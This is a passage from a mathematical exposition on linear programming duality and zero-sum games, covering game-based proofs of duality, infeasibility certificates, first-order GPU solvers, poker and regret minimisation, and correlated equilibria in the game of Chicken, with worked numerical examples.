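In larger systems some sign conditions remain. We then eliminate the free unknowns by ordinary linear algebra and solve the Dantzig game for the smaller system. Each inconclusive round frees at least one more unknown, so at most n games are needed. The same idea proves duality from the minimax theorem. The minimax theorem gives Ville's and Gordan's theorems. Eliminating unknowns then leads from Gordan's theorem to Tucker's, and Farkas' lemma follows. In this proof, Adler frees in a single step all the unknowns that can ever be positive, and von Stengel gives a more direct version.

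Adler's other repair requires only one game. It adds the constraint x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ β, which bounds the feasible region. Moving along a nonzero d would eventually violate this constraint, so no such d exists and every optimal strategy has t > 0. β must be large enough not to exclude every solution. The argument from Carathéodory's theorem and Cramer's rule that guarantees short solutions also gives a suitable β. For integer data with entries of at most θ in absolute value, β = m(√m·θ)ᵐ + 1 is enough.

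If the bounded system has no solution, neither does the original. But the multipliers that prove this may include a positive one for the added constraint. In that case they are not a Farkas certificate that the original system is infeasible, and anyone checking the proof would also have to check the calculation of β.

### Games that always return a certificate

In *A canonical game*, Brooks and Reny (2023) construct a game in which the column player proposes a solution and the row player looks for a fault in it. The column player's strategy assigns probabilities x to the unknowns and y to the constraints, and represents the proposal Kx and Ky, where K is a large constant. An extra blank column allows the entries of a proposal to add up to less than K. The row player chooses one of the conditions that an optimal pair must meet (the primal constraints, the dual constraints and b·y ≤ c·x) and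 receives the amount by which the proposal violates it. This payment is negative if the proposal meets the condition with slack.

In the example, always choosing x₁ now proposes x = (K, 0) and y = 0. This violates the dual constraint y ≥ 1 by 1, so the row player earns 1, and the strategy is no longer optimal. In general the value is 0 if an optimal pair exists, and every optimal column strategy then gives one. Otherwise the value is positive, and every optimal row strategy contains what Brooks and Reny call an *unbounded direction*, nonnegative vectors x and y with

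Ax ≤ 0, yA ≥ 0 and b·y < c·x.

As in Dantzig's game, this proves that at least one of the programs is infeasible. To guarantee it, K must be larger than a bound like Adler's, because it must allow for certain solutions of the system in which every condition is relaxed by the same amount. These solutions exist even if the original programs have no solution.

Von Stengel's game keeps Dantzig's matrix B and adds one row for the row player. This row pays 1 in every column except the last, where it pays −M. Let v be the value of the new game. It is never negative, because the row player can ignore the new row. If M is large enough, there are two possible outcomes:

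- **v = 0.** This happens exactly when both programs are feasible. Every optimal column strategy (y, x, t) then has t > 0, and x/t and y/t are optimal solutions.
- **v > 0.** Every optimal row strategy (y, x, r, s), where s is the probability of the new row, has r = 0 and s = v. Its x and y form an unbounded direction.

When v = 0, the new row requires the entries of x and y to add up to at most Mt. If t were 0, x and y would also be 0, and the probabilities could not sum to 1. In the example, the new row rules out always choosing x₁, since its payoff against that strategy would be 1.

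When v > 0, the hard part is to show that s = v, which von Stengel does without using strong duality. Given s = v, the new row contributes exactly v against each column for y or x, so the other rows must contribute at least 0, which means Ax ≤ rb and yA ≥ rc. Against the last column the new row contributes −Mv, so the other rows must contribute at least (M + 1)v, which means c·x − b·y ≥ (M + 1)v > 0. If r were positive, x/r and y/r would be feasible and violate weak duality. So r = 0, and x and y form an unbounded direction.

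We can check this on the smallest pair in which both programs are infeasible, which is to maximise x subject to 0·x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0. With M = 2 the game is

| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **x** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **t** | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **New row** | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The row player can guarantee 1/4 by playing the new row with probability 1/4 and dividing the remaining 3/4 between the first two rows in any proportion. If the first row gets the full 3/4, then y = 3/4, x = 0 and b·y = −3/4, which proves that the primal is infeasible but leaves the dual undecided. If both rows get 3/8, we have certificates that both programs are infeasible. So solving the game always proves that at least one program is infeasible, and we can tell which from the signs of b·y and c·x, but it may not show that the other is infeasible too.

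The value v also measures how far the programs are from being feasible. If every constraint is relaxed by w, the smallest w that makes both programs feasible is (M + 1)/(1/v − 1). Here this is 3/(4 − 1) = 1, which is the amount by which 0·x ≤ −1 must be relaxed.

### How large M has to be

The constant M must not exclude all optimal solutions, so its size depends on the same kind of determinant bound as β. Let ℓ = m + n + 1, and let g and h be the largest numerator and denominator in the data, ignoring signs. Von Stengel proves that

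M = ℓ!·ℓ·g^ℓ·h^(ℓ² + ℓ) + 1

is enough. For whole-number data, each entry of a suitable solution is at most ℓ!·g^ℓ, and at most ℓ entries are nonzero. The powers of h come from clearing fractions.

M is enormous, but its logarithm is roughly ℓ log ℓ + ℓ log g + (ℓ² + ℓ) log h, so its number of digits is polynomial in the length of the data. For a program with 50 constraints, 50 unknowns and whole numbers up to 1,000, M has 465 digits. That is easy to write down, although it far exceeds the largest number that ordinary double-precision arithmetic can represent, about 10³⁰⁸. Solvers can use self-dual embeddings, a more practical relative of Dantzig's game.

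The table compares the constructions. For Adler's, m and n count the equations and unknowns of the system Ax = b.

| | Games to solve | Rows × columns | Large constant | Result if there is no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dantzig** | 1 | (m+n+1) × (m+n+1) | None | Certificate, or nothing |
| **Adler, elimination** | Up to n | At most (m+n+3) × (m+n+3) | None | Farkas certificate |
| **Adler, bounded** | 1 | (m+n+4) × (m+n+4) | β | Proof that relies on β |
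| **Brooks and Reny** | 1 | (m+n+1) × (m+n+1) | K, multiplying A, b and c | Unbounded direction |
| **von Stengel** | 1 | (m+n+2) × (m+n+1) | M, in one entry | Unbounded direction |

Adler's games are larger than the table shows when used for optimisation, because combining the primal and dual into equations roughly triples the size. Roughgarden's pair needs at least 17 rows instead of 5 or 6. But elimination works for arbitrary real data, whereas the single-game methods need a bound on the size of solutions, and in 2013 nobody knew how to compute one for real numbers in strongly polynomial time. Of the two games that return an unbounded direction, von Stengel's keeps the zero blocks of B, while Brooks and Reny's fills the matrix but has a shorter proof.

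### Games with the constraint matrix itself

When b and c are strictly positive, there is a much simpler game. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, divide each entry aᵢⱼ of A by bᵢcⱼ and use the result as the payoff matrix. For the smoothie seller this gives

| | Smoothie 1 | Smoothie 2 | Smoothie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
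| **Oranges** | 1/15 | 0 | 1/18 |
| **Bananas** | 1/25 | 1/40 | 1/60 |
| **Strawberries** | 0 | 1/12 | 1/36 |

Each entry is the share of an ingredient's stock that a smoothie uses up per dollar of profit. The column player picks a smoothie and wants this share to be small, while the row player picks an ingredient and wants it to be large. The optimal column strategy, (5/9, 4/9, 0), gives the share of the $27 profit from each smoothie. The optimal row strategy, (5/9, 0, 4/9), gives the share of the stock's value from each ingredient. The value of the game is 1/27, the reciprocal of the maximum profit.

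Dantzig's game for this program would be 7×7, and each player would have to solve both the primal and the dual at once, whereas here each player solves only one. If the program is unbounded, the game's value is zero or negative, and an optimal column strategy gives an improving ray.

Von Neumann had used this scaling in 1953 for the assignment problem. One player, the hider, secretly picks a person and a job, and the other player names a person or a job. If the guess is part of the pair, the hider pays 1 divided by the value of assigning that person to that job. For 70 people and 70 jobs, the matrix has 140 rows and 4,900 columns. Adler and colleagues also cover programs with arbitrary b and c if A has no negative entries, but they leave the general case open and expect it to need a new approach.

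### Are the two theorems equivalent?

Linear programming and solving zero-sum games are computationally equivalent, in that an algorithm for either problem solves the other with modest extra work. Adler and colleagues add that the single-game reductions need only logarithmic working memory, which makes solving matrix games P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

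Proving duality from the minimax theorem takes more work than the converse. Brooks and Reny defend the word "equivalent" by counting an unbounded direction as a solution of a linear program. Every linear program then has a solution, as every game does, and each kind of problem can be converted into the other. Von Stengel, who avoids the word, concludes that getting from minimax to duality takes "quite a bit of linear algebra". They agree on the mathematics, but von Stengel's description fits the constructions better. The minimax theorem amounts to Ville's theorem, whose right-hand sides are all zero, so using it can produce a direction when we want a point. Each repair needs either elimination or a bound on the size of solutions to exclude that case, and neither comes from the minimax theorem.

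### Conic programs

Conic programs replace the nonnegative vectors of a linear program with another convex cone, such as the positive semidefinite matrices. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (Dimou, 2023) studies games whose strategy sets are slices of such cones, just as the set of mixed strategies is a slice of the nonnegative vectors. The minimax theorem holds for all these games and follows from strong duality for a suitable pair of conic programs.

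The converse holds only "almost always". Given two feasible conic programs, Dimou builds a game from A alone, with considerable freedom in choosing the slices. If its value is not zero, at least one of the programs is *strictly feasible*, meaning that it has a point that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and the optimal values are equal. If the value is zero, the players' optimal strategies sometimes settle the matter, but sometimes the two programs really do have different values. In one of Dimou's examples, the task is to find a positive semidefinite 3×3 matrix X that minimises X₂₂ + X₃₃ subject to

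X₃₃ − 2X₁₂ ≥ 1 and X₂₂ ≤ 0.

The second condition forces X₂₂ = 0 and therefore X₁₂ = 0, so X₃₃ ≥ 1 and the minimum is 1. The dual maximises y₁ over nonnegative y₁ and y₂ for which the matrix with rows (0, y₁, 0), (y₁, 1 + y₂, 0) and (0, 0, 1 − y₁) is positive semidefinite. The zero in the top-left corner forces y₁ = 0, so the maximum is 0.

Dimou reports that Ickstadt and colleagues had already extended Dantzig's game to semidefinite programs. In this example, every optimal strategy of that game falls into the gap. A strategy with t > 0 would give solutions with equal values, and a strict inequality in the last row would show that one of the programs is infeasible, but neither is possible here. For linear programs, the gap meant that we had picked the wrong optimal strategy, which an extra row could exclude, but in this example there is no better one.

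The gap can also appear when the primal and dual values agree. Another of Dimou's examples minimises X₁₁ + X₃₃ subject to 2X₁₂ ≥ 1 and X₂₂ ≥ X₃₃. The objective gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it, since X₁₁ = 0 would force X₁₂ = 0. The semidefinite version of Dantzig's game has only one optimal strategy, which is inconclusive, but Dimou's criterion shows that the values are equal.

Dimou also proves that the minimax theorem for these games is equivalent to a generalised form of Ville's theorem. Both theorems hold for the semidefinite pair with values 1 and 0, so the minimax theorem implies strong duality for conic programs only under a further assumption, such as strict feasibility.

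## Solving zero-sum games and checking the answer

Turning a game into a linear program is simpler than the reverse. In the running game, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), the column player wants a strategy q that minimizes the upper bound v on the expected payment. If v is positive, we can divide the constraints by v to eliminate one unknown. Von Stengel makes v positive by adding a constant to every payoff, which raises the value by that constant and leaves the optimal strategies unchanged. Adding 3 gives the rows (6, 2) and (1, 4).

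The column player now needs 6q₁ + 2q₂ ≤ v and q₁ + 4q₂ ≤ v. Let x = q/v. The entries of q sum to 1, so those of x sum to 1/v, and the smallest cap corresponds to the largest sum. The program is to maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to

- 6x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1
- x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1

with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative. Both constraints hold with equality at x = (1/11, 5/22), where the sum is 7/22. The shifted game therefore has the value 22/7, and the original game has the value 22/7 − 3 = 1/7. Multiplying x by 22/7 gives q = (2/7, 5/7). The dual has the solution y = (3/22, 4/22), and the same scaling turns it into the row player's strategy, (3/7, 4/7).

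### The last table of the simplex method

The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region along its edges. Give each constraint a slack, s₁ = 1 − 6x₁ − 2x₂ and s₂ = 1 − x₁ − 4x₂, and write z for the objective x₁ + x₂. At the starting corner, x = (0, 0), raising x₁ improves z until s₁ reaches 0 at x₁ = 1/6. Solving the first equation for x₁ and substituting gives z = 1/6 − s₁/6 + 2x₂/3, so raising x₂ still helps, until s₂ reaches 0 as well. A second substitution gives the final table:

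- x₁ = 1/11 − (2/11)s₁ + (1/11)s₂
- x₂ = 5/22 + (1/22)s₁ − (3/11)s₂
- z = 7/22 − (3/22)s₁ − (4/22)s₂

Slacks can't be negative, so z is at most 7/22 by the last line, and it equals 7/22 when both slacks are 0. The coefficients 3/22 and 4/22 in that line are the dual solution. We can check the bound without the substitutions by multiplying the two original constraints by these numbers and adding them, which gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7/22.

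An infeasible program leaves a different trace. For the earlier system x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −5, the same kind of substitution produces the row

s₂ = −1 − x₂ − s₁.

The right side is negative for all nonnegative x₂ and s₁. Moving all the unknowns to the left gives s₁ + s₂ + x₂ = −1, and the coefficients of the slacks, 1 and 1, are the Farkas certificate. If the program is unbounded, the method instead finds an unknown that can increase without limit without reducing any other to 0, which gives an improving ray.

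The linear program for a matrix game always has an optimum, so it is never infeasible or unbounded. Infeasibility can arise when we ask whether the column player can hold the payoff to a given threshold. If the column player can't, the certificate of infeasibility contains, up to scaling, a row strategy that guarantees more than the threshold.

### Self-dual embeddings

Interior-point methods move through the interior of the feasible region instead of along its edges. For an infeasible or unbounded program, the optimality conditions have no solution, so an iterative method has nothing to converge to (Lu and Tang, 2026, *H-PDLP*). The usual remedy is a *homogeneous self-dual embedding*. It keeps the conditions for an optimal strategy in Dantzig's game, Ax ≤ tb, yA ≥ tc and b·y ≤ c·x, but drops the requirement that the entries of x, y and t sum to 1. Let κ be the slack in the last condition,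 c·x − b·y. As in the game, a positive t gives optimal solutions, a positive κ gives an improving ray or a Farkas certificate, and if both are zero we learn nothing.

Interior-point methods avoid the uninformative case because their iterates stay away from the boundary and approach a strictly complementary solution in the limit. In such a solution, exactly one of t and κ is positive. Tucker's theorem, which repaired Dantzig's proof, guarantees that a strictly complementary solution exists, and commercial solvers use interior-point methods to approach one.

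Simplex and interior-point methods can return either a solution or a Farkas certificate. The standard ellipsoid method can return only a solution. In *An Oblivious Ellipsoid Algorithm for Solving a System of (In)Feasible Linear Inequalities* (2020), Lamperski, Freund and Todd therefore develop a version that can return either. They point out that one could also run the standard method on a system and its alternative in parallel and stop when either run succeeds.

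### Certificates from iterates that diverge

Simplex and interior-point methods rely on factorising matrices, which becomes expensive for very large programs. *First-order methods* only multiply vectors by the constraint matrix, and graphics processors (GPUs) do this quickly. The one behind most recent solvers is the *primal-dual hybrid gradient* method, or PDHG. It treats the program as a contest between x and y, and repeats two updates with a small step size η:

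- x⁺ = max(0, x + η(c − yA))
- y⁺ = max(0, y + η(A(2x⁺ − x) − b))

An unknown increases if its return per unit exceeds the cost, at prices y, of the resources it uses, and a price increases if demand exceeds supply. The term 2x⁺ − x extrapolates the latest change in x by one more step, which keeps the unknowns and prices from cycling.

If an optimum exists, x and y converge to one. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, studied what happens if none does. They proved that the iterates settle into steady motion along a ray, and that the direction of the ray contains the certificates. We can watch this in a program with one unknown, which is to maximise x subject to x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0. With η = 1/2 and a start at zero, the iterates are:

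| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **y** | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.125 | 2.5625 | 3.0625 | 3.5625 |

From step 4 onwards, x stays at 0 and y rises by 1/2 each time. The difference r = 1/2 satisfies rA = 1/2 ≥ 0 and b·r = −1/2 < 0, so it certifies that the program is infeasible.

In general, y diverges exactly when the primal is infeasible, and x diverges exactly when the dual is infeasible. Both are infeasible in the earlier example with constraints x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 and objective x₁ + x₂, and all four entries of x and y grow by η at every step from the start.

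One can also estimate the direction by dividing the current iterate by the number of steps, k. This is slower in the example, where y/k is still 0.505625 at step 100. But in the worst case the error of the differences shrinks only like 1/√k, compared with 1/k for the divided iterates. Once the set of unknowns that stay at zero stops changing, the error of the differences falls by a constant factor per step. Reaching that point can take a very long time, and the proof of this faster rate needs a nondegeneracy condition. Applegate and colleagues therefore recommend testing both estimates, along with a scaled average of the iterates, and their experiments support this.

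Later solvers use Halpern iteration, which pulls each iterate slightly back towards an anchor point, and they reset the anchor from time to time. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), this gives the faster convergence without the nondegeneracy condition. *cuPDLPx* (2025) takes three candidate rays from such a run (the latest difference between iterates, the current iterate and the displacement from the anchor) and tests each against the conditions in Farkas' lemma. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) tests the differences between successive iterates, which avoids solving an auxiliary program. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) analyses infeasibility detection for a related splitting method.

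The theory of detecting infeasible and unbounded programs is ahead of the practice. Lu and Tang write that in their experience reliable detection is still a challenge for GPU solvers of this family, whose published tests have mostly used programs that have an optimum. The standard Netlib collection of infeasible programs is small and contains no unbounded ones, so Lu and Tang assembled 229 infeasible and 105 unbounded programs, the largest with 59 million nonzero coefficients.

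Lu and Tang's solver, H-PDLP, applies a generalised PDHG to the self-dual embedding, which always has a solution to converge to. One solution is x = 0, y = 0, t = 0, which proves nothing about the original problem, so Lu and Tang give a condition on the starting point that keeps the iterates away from zero. They use their comparisons to help explain the approach, and don't argue that H-PDLP is better than existing solvers.

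### Rounding and exact arithmetic

All these solvers normally use floating-point numbers, so their certificates are rounded. A rounded mixed strategy still proves a bound on the value if its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. But a Farkas certificate for a system with free unknowns is usually invalid after rounding, because the coefficients of those unknowns must cancel exactly.

Take the first system of all, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ −3, with its multipliers 3, 2 and 5. A solver might scale them to a vector of length 1 and print (0.49, 0.32, 0.81). The weighted sum is then

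0.02x₂ ≤ −0.15,

which isn't a contradiction, because x₂ = −7.5 satisfies it. With a third decimal, (0.487, 0.324, 0.811), the sum becomes 0.002x₂ ≤ −0.161, which allows x₂ = −80.5. Each extra digit pushes the hypothetical solution further away without excluding it. If we knew from elsewhere that x₂ lies between −5 and 5, the two-decimal version would already be a proof.

Tolerances can also make a solver accept a certificate of infeasibility for a system that has a solution. For example, the system −0.000001x ≤ −1 with x ≥ 0 has the solution x = 1,000,000. The multiplier r = 1 gives b·r = −1, as required, and rA = −0.000001, which misses the condition rA ≥ 0 by one millionth. A solver that ignores violations of that size would report infeasibility. *cuPDLPx* applies two tolerances, a limit on the relative violation and a minimum for the normalised margin by which b·r is negative. These reduce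 the risk, but no fixed tolerance removes it.

We can fix this by using the floating-point answer only to identify which entries are nonzero, then computing those entries again exactly. In the first example, all three multipliers are positive, so they must satisfy y₁ + y₂ = y₃ and 2y₁ = 3y₂. Setting y₃ = 1 gives (3/5, 2/5, 1), an exact certificate. QSopt_ex, an exact solver that David Applegate, William Cook, Sanjeeb Dash and Daniel Espinoza described in 2007, uses the same principle. It solves the program in floating point, checks the final corner in rational arithmetic, and tries again with more digits if the check fails.

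Bounds from rounded strategies are sometimes enough to determine the value of a game exactly. In the running example, they confined the value to the interval from 0.14 to 0.16. The value of a 2×2 game with whole-number payoffs is either one of the payoffs or a fraction whose denominator is the difference between the two diagonal sums. With payoffs from −2 to 3, this difference is at most 10. The only fraction in the interval with a denominator of 10 or less is 1/7, so the value is exactly 1/7. Larger games have much larger denominators and need a narrower interval, but Cramer's rule also bounds their denominators.

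### A strongly polynomial algorithm

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes the algorithm as deterministic and reports that the key claims in its paper are formalised in Lean.

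For a matrix game with m rows and n columns, one can compute the exact value and a pair of optimal strategies in a number of operations that depends only on m and n, not on how many digits the payoffs have.

Earlier partial results gave little help with games. In 1986 Éva Tardos published an algorithm whose operation count depends on the entries of A but not on b or c. In the program for a matrix game, b and c consist of ones and all the payoffs are in A, so this settled only games with small payoffs, such as those scored only as a win, loss or draw. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs*, covered programs with at most two nonzero entries in each row, or in each column, of the matrix. After the shift every payoff is positive, so a game fits this description only if one player has at most two pure strategies. Finding a strongly polynomial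 algorithm for games was no easier than finding one for all linear programs, because Adler's elimination method solves a linear program by solving at most n games.

The new algorithm may still be slow in practice. A strongly polynomial bound limits how the work grows in the worst case, but the polynomial may have a high degree or large constants. The ellipsoid method has had a polynomial bound since 1979, yet it is still far slower on ordinary programs than the simplex method, whose standard versions have no such bound. For now, an existing solver is still the better starting point for a large game.

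Another result released on the same day disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path of polynomial length joins any two corners of a polytope. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) still described the conjecture in February as the central open problem of its area. Because it is false, a simplex method that visits only corners and moves only along edges can't be polynomial, however it chooses its next edge. Huiberts regards the practical relevance as limited because real implementations don't work that way. For instance, they perturb the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with perturbed bounds run in polynomial time. The smallest polytope in the construction also has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹.

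Kalai lists a third advance, a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which both chance and the players determine the next position. As with linear programming before 1979, both "the value is at least v" and its negation had short proofs, but nobody knew how to find them in polynomial time.

### The sequence form

A matrix is a poor way to write down a game with several moves, because a pure strategy must specify an action for every situation the player might face. Suppose each player puts 1 into a pot. The row player draws a high or a low card with equal probability, looks at it, and either checks or bets another 1. After a check, the row player wins 1 with the high card and loses 1 with the low card. After a bet, the column player, who hasn't seen the card, either folds and loses 1 or calls, which raises the stakes to 2.

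The row player has four pure strategies here. With 52 different cards instead of two, there would be 2⁵², about 4.5 quadrillion. But the expected payoff depends only on how often the player bets with each card, which takes only two numbers per card, one for betting and one for checking.

Let h be the probability of betting with the high card and g the probability of betting with the low one, that is, of bluffing. If the column player always calls, the expected payment is (h − g)/2. If the column player always folds, it is g. So the row player has to maximise u subject to

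- u ≤ (h − g)/2
- u ≤ g

with h and g between 0 and 1. Taking 2/3 of the first line and 1/3 of the second gives u ≤ h/3 ≤ 1/3. Betting always with the high card and a third of the time with the low one achieves 1/3, so this is the value. The multipliers are again the opponent's strategy, since the column player should call with probability 2/3 and fold with probability 1/3.

If the row player has a second decision after betting, the probabilities along a path multiply, and the payoff is no longer linear in them. The *sequence form* makes the payoff linear again by using a different set of unknowns, one weight for each *sequence*. A sequence is a list of one player's own actions on the way to some point of the tree, and its weight is the product of that player's probabilities for those actions. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each decision point the weights of the possible continuations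 add up to the weight of the sequence that led there.

Suppose the column player can also raise after a bet. A row player who bluffs with weight 1/3 might then fold to a raise with weight 1/4 and call it with weight 1/12. Dividing these weights by 1/3 gives the probabilities of folding and calling at that decision, 3/4 and 1/4.

The expected payment is now linear in each player's weights. The program expresses the opponent's best reply by adding one unknown for each of the opponent's decision points, representing what the opponent can still achieve from there. The program is about as large as the game tree. It requires *perfect recall*, which means players never forget what they knew or did. I. V. Romanovskii published the idea in Russian in 1962, and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and von Stengel developed it independently in the 1990s.

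### Regret minimisation

For the largest games, even this program is too big to solve directly, so it is easier to let two learning algorithms play each other many times. After each round, each player computes its average *regret*, which is how far its average payoff so far falls short of what the best single action would have averaged against the same opponent.

If both players have small regrets, this proves that their average strategies are nearly optimal. Let w be the average payment over all rounds, and let p̄ and q̄ be the row and column players' average strategies. The row player's regret is the largest entry of Aq̄ minus w, and the column player's is w minus the smallest entry of p̄A. When we add the two regrets, w cancels, so their sum is the gap between the cap that q̄ places on the row player's payoff and the payoff that p̄ guarantees.

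*Regret matching* is one way to keep regret small. A player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring actions with negative regret. In the running game, suppose both players start with probabilities of 1/2. The row player then plays (1, 0) and (3/8, 5/8), while the column player plays (0, 1) twice. After three rounds the averages are p̄ = (5/8, 3/8) and q̄ = (1/6, 5/6). The row player gets at least −1/4 by playing p̄ and at most 1/2 against q̄, so the gap is still 3/4. This equals the sum of the players' average regrets, which are 2/3 for the row player and 1/12 for the column player.

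The gap shrinks because these probabilities always make the vector of new regrets perpendicular to the vector of accumulated positive regrets. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the accumulated vector then grows by at most the squared length of the new one. Total regret therefore grows at most like the square root of the number of rounds, and average regret tends to 0. For the running game, no regret in a single round exceeds 5, so the gap after T rounds is at most √(200/T). This bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 2 million rounds, a very large number for a 2×2 game, but the bound is loose and each round takes little computation.

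In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended the method to game trees. Their algorithm, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, runs a separate regret minimiser at every decision point. They proved that the total regret is at most the sum of the regrets at these points.

### Large games and small certificates

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has more than 10¹³ decision points even with equivalent hands merged. Michael Bowling and colleagues reported in 2015 that a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation had found a strategy for it in about 900 core-years of computing. Against a perfect opponent, the strategy loses at most 0.000986 big blinds a hand, averaged over the two seats, where the big blind is the larger forced bet. They calculated that a person who played 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably tell the strategy from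 perfect play. They also bounded the dealer's advantage between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds a hand.

A game can be solved exactly if it can be made small enough. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm merged strategically equivalent situations in Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game. This reduced its sequence-form program from 91 million rows to 1.2 million, few enough for an interior-point solver to handle. In checkers, which has no hidden information, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Their proof covers only a small fraction of the game's positions, which number about 5 × 10²⁰.

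The checkers proof can leave out most positions because each bound needs only part of the tree. To prove that the row player can guarantee some payoff, we need one good move at each of the row player's turns and every reply at each of the opponent's. A game that lasts ten turns, with ten possible moves at each, has 10¹⁰ possible endings. A proof of either bound needs only 100,000 of them.

Matrix games also have small certificates if we accept a small gap. Suppose we draw k rows at random from an optimal strategy for the row player, who then plays each draw equally often. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that this strategy falls more than ε below the value of the game against a given column is at most e^(−2kε²). With a million columns and ε = 0.05, 2,764 draws make these chances add up to less than 1, so some list of 2,764 rows comes within 0.05 of the value against every column.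 This bound doesn't depend on the number of rows in the game.

Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm combined the two ideas in 2020 for trees with hidden information. Their certificates leave parts of the tree unexplored, using the lowest possible payoff there to bound what the row player can guarantee and the highest to bound what the column player concedes. Checking a certificate takes time proportional to its size, and the best certificate for the part explored so far comes from a linear program or from regret minimisation. In their experiments, very small certificates often existed, some of them exact, even for infinite games. They also proved that some families of games with hidden information have no small certificate, not even an approximate one.

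## Why every finite game has a correlated equilibrium

Most games have no value in the zero-sum sense, because one player's gain need not be another's loss. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's mixed strategy is a best reply to the others'. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed a more permissive concept. A mediator draws a recommended action for each player from a joint distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own recommendation. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by deviating from their recommendation while the others follow theirs.

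A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are drawn independently. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so every finite game also has a correlated equilibrium. Nash's proof uses a fixed-point theorem, but the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, so Farkas' lemma ought to be enough to show that they have a solution. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) gave a proof that needs only linear duality. It also extended the result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

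### The game of Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare or chicken out. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Dare | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Chicken** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ be the probabilities of (Dare, Dare), (Dare, Chicken), (Chicken, Dare) and (Chicken, Chicken), with the row player's action first. When the row player hears "dare", the column player has heard "dare" with weight x₁ and "chicken" with weight x₂. Obeying earns 0 in the first case and 7 in the second, while switching earns 2 and 6. So the row player has no reason to switch if (0 − 2)x₁ + (7 − 6)x₂ ≥ 0. The four *incentive constraints* are

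- row player, Dare to Chicken: −2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0
- row player, Chicken to Dare: 2x₃ − x₄ ≥ 0
- column player, Dare to Chicken: −2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0
- column player, Chicken to Dare: 2x₂ − x₄ ≥ 0

Putting weight 1 on every profile except mutual daring, x = (0, 1, 1, 1), makes all four left sides equal to 1. Dividing by 3 turns the weights into probabilities. A player who hears "chicken" knows that the other is equally likely to chicken out or dare, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from daring. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other will chicken out, and gets 7 from obeying instead of 6 from chickening out.

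Each player earns 5 on average, compared with 14/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where each dares with probability 1/3. The mediator can raise this to 5.25 by recommending (Chicken, Chicken) half the time and each of the two profiles where exactly one player dares a quarter of the time. Multipliers of 3/4 on the second and fourth constraints prove that no correlated equilibrium has a higher total. The left sides of these constraints are nonnegative, so adding 3/4 of each to the total payoff, 9x₂ + 9x₃ + 12x₄, cannot lower it. The result is 10.5(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which is at most 10.5.

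Correlation doesn't always raise payoffs. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to dare is also a correlated equilibrium, but it gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.5, less than the mixed equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* uses a version of Chicken in which the light does better than the mixed equilibrium. Each driver gets 4 if both stop and 0 if they crash, and if only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The light then gives each driver an expected payoff of 3, compared with 5/2 in the mixed equilibrium.

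### The program and its dual

In a general finite game, the matrix U has a row for each player and each ordered pair of that player's actions, i and j, and a column for each profile. If the player uses i in the profile, the entry is the payoff of i minus the payoff that j would have earned against the same actions of the others. Otherwise it is 0. The incentive constraints are then Ux ≥ 0, and the program is

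maximise the sum of the entries of x subject to Ux ≥ 0, x ≥ 0.

Its dual is to find a y with yU ≤ −1 and y ≥ 0. The primal is the homogeneous program from the section on duals, so it has a nonzero feasible x exactly when the dual is infeasible. We can scale any such x to a correlated equilibrium.

For Chicken, the dual has one multiplier for each incentive constraint and one inequality for each profile:

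- (Dare, Dare): −2y₁ − 2y₃ ≤ −1
- (Dare, Chicken): y₁ + 2y₄ ≤ −1
- (Chicken, Dare): 2y₂ + y₃ ≤ −1
- (Chicken, Chicken): −y₂ − y₄ ≤ −1

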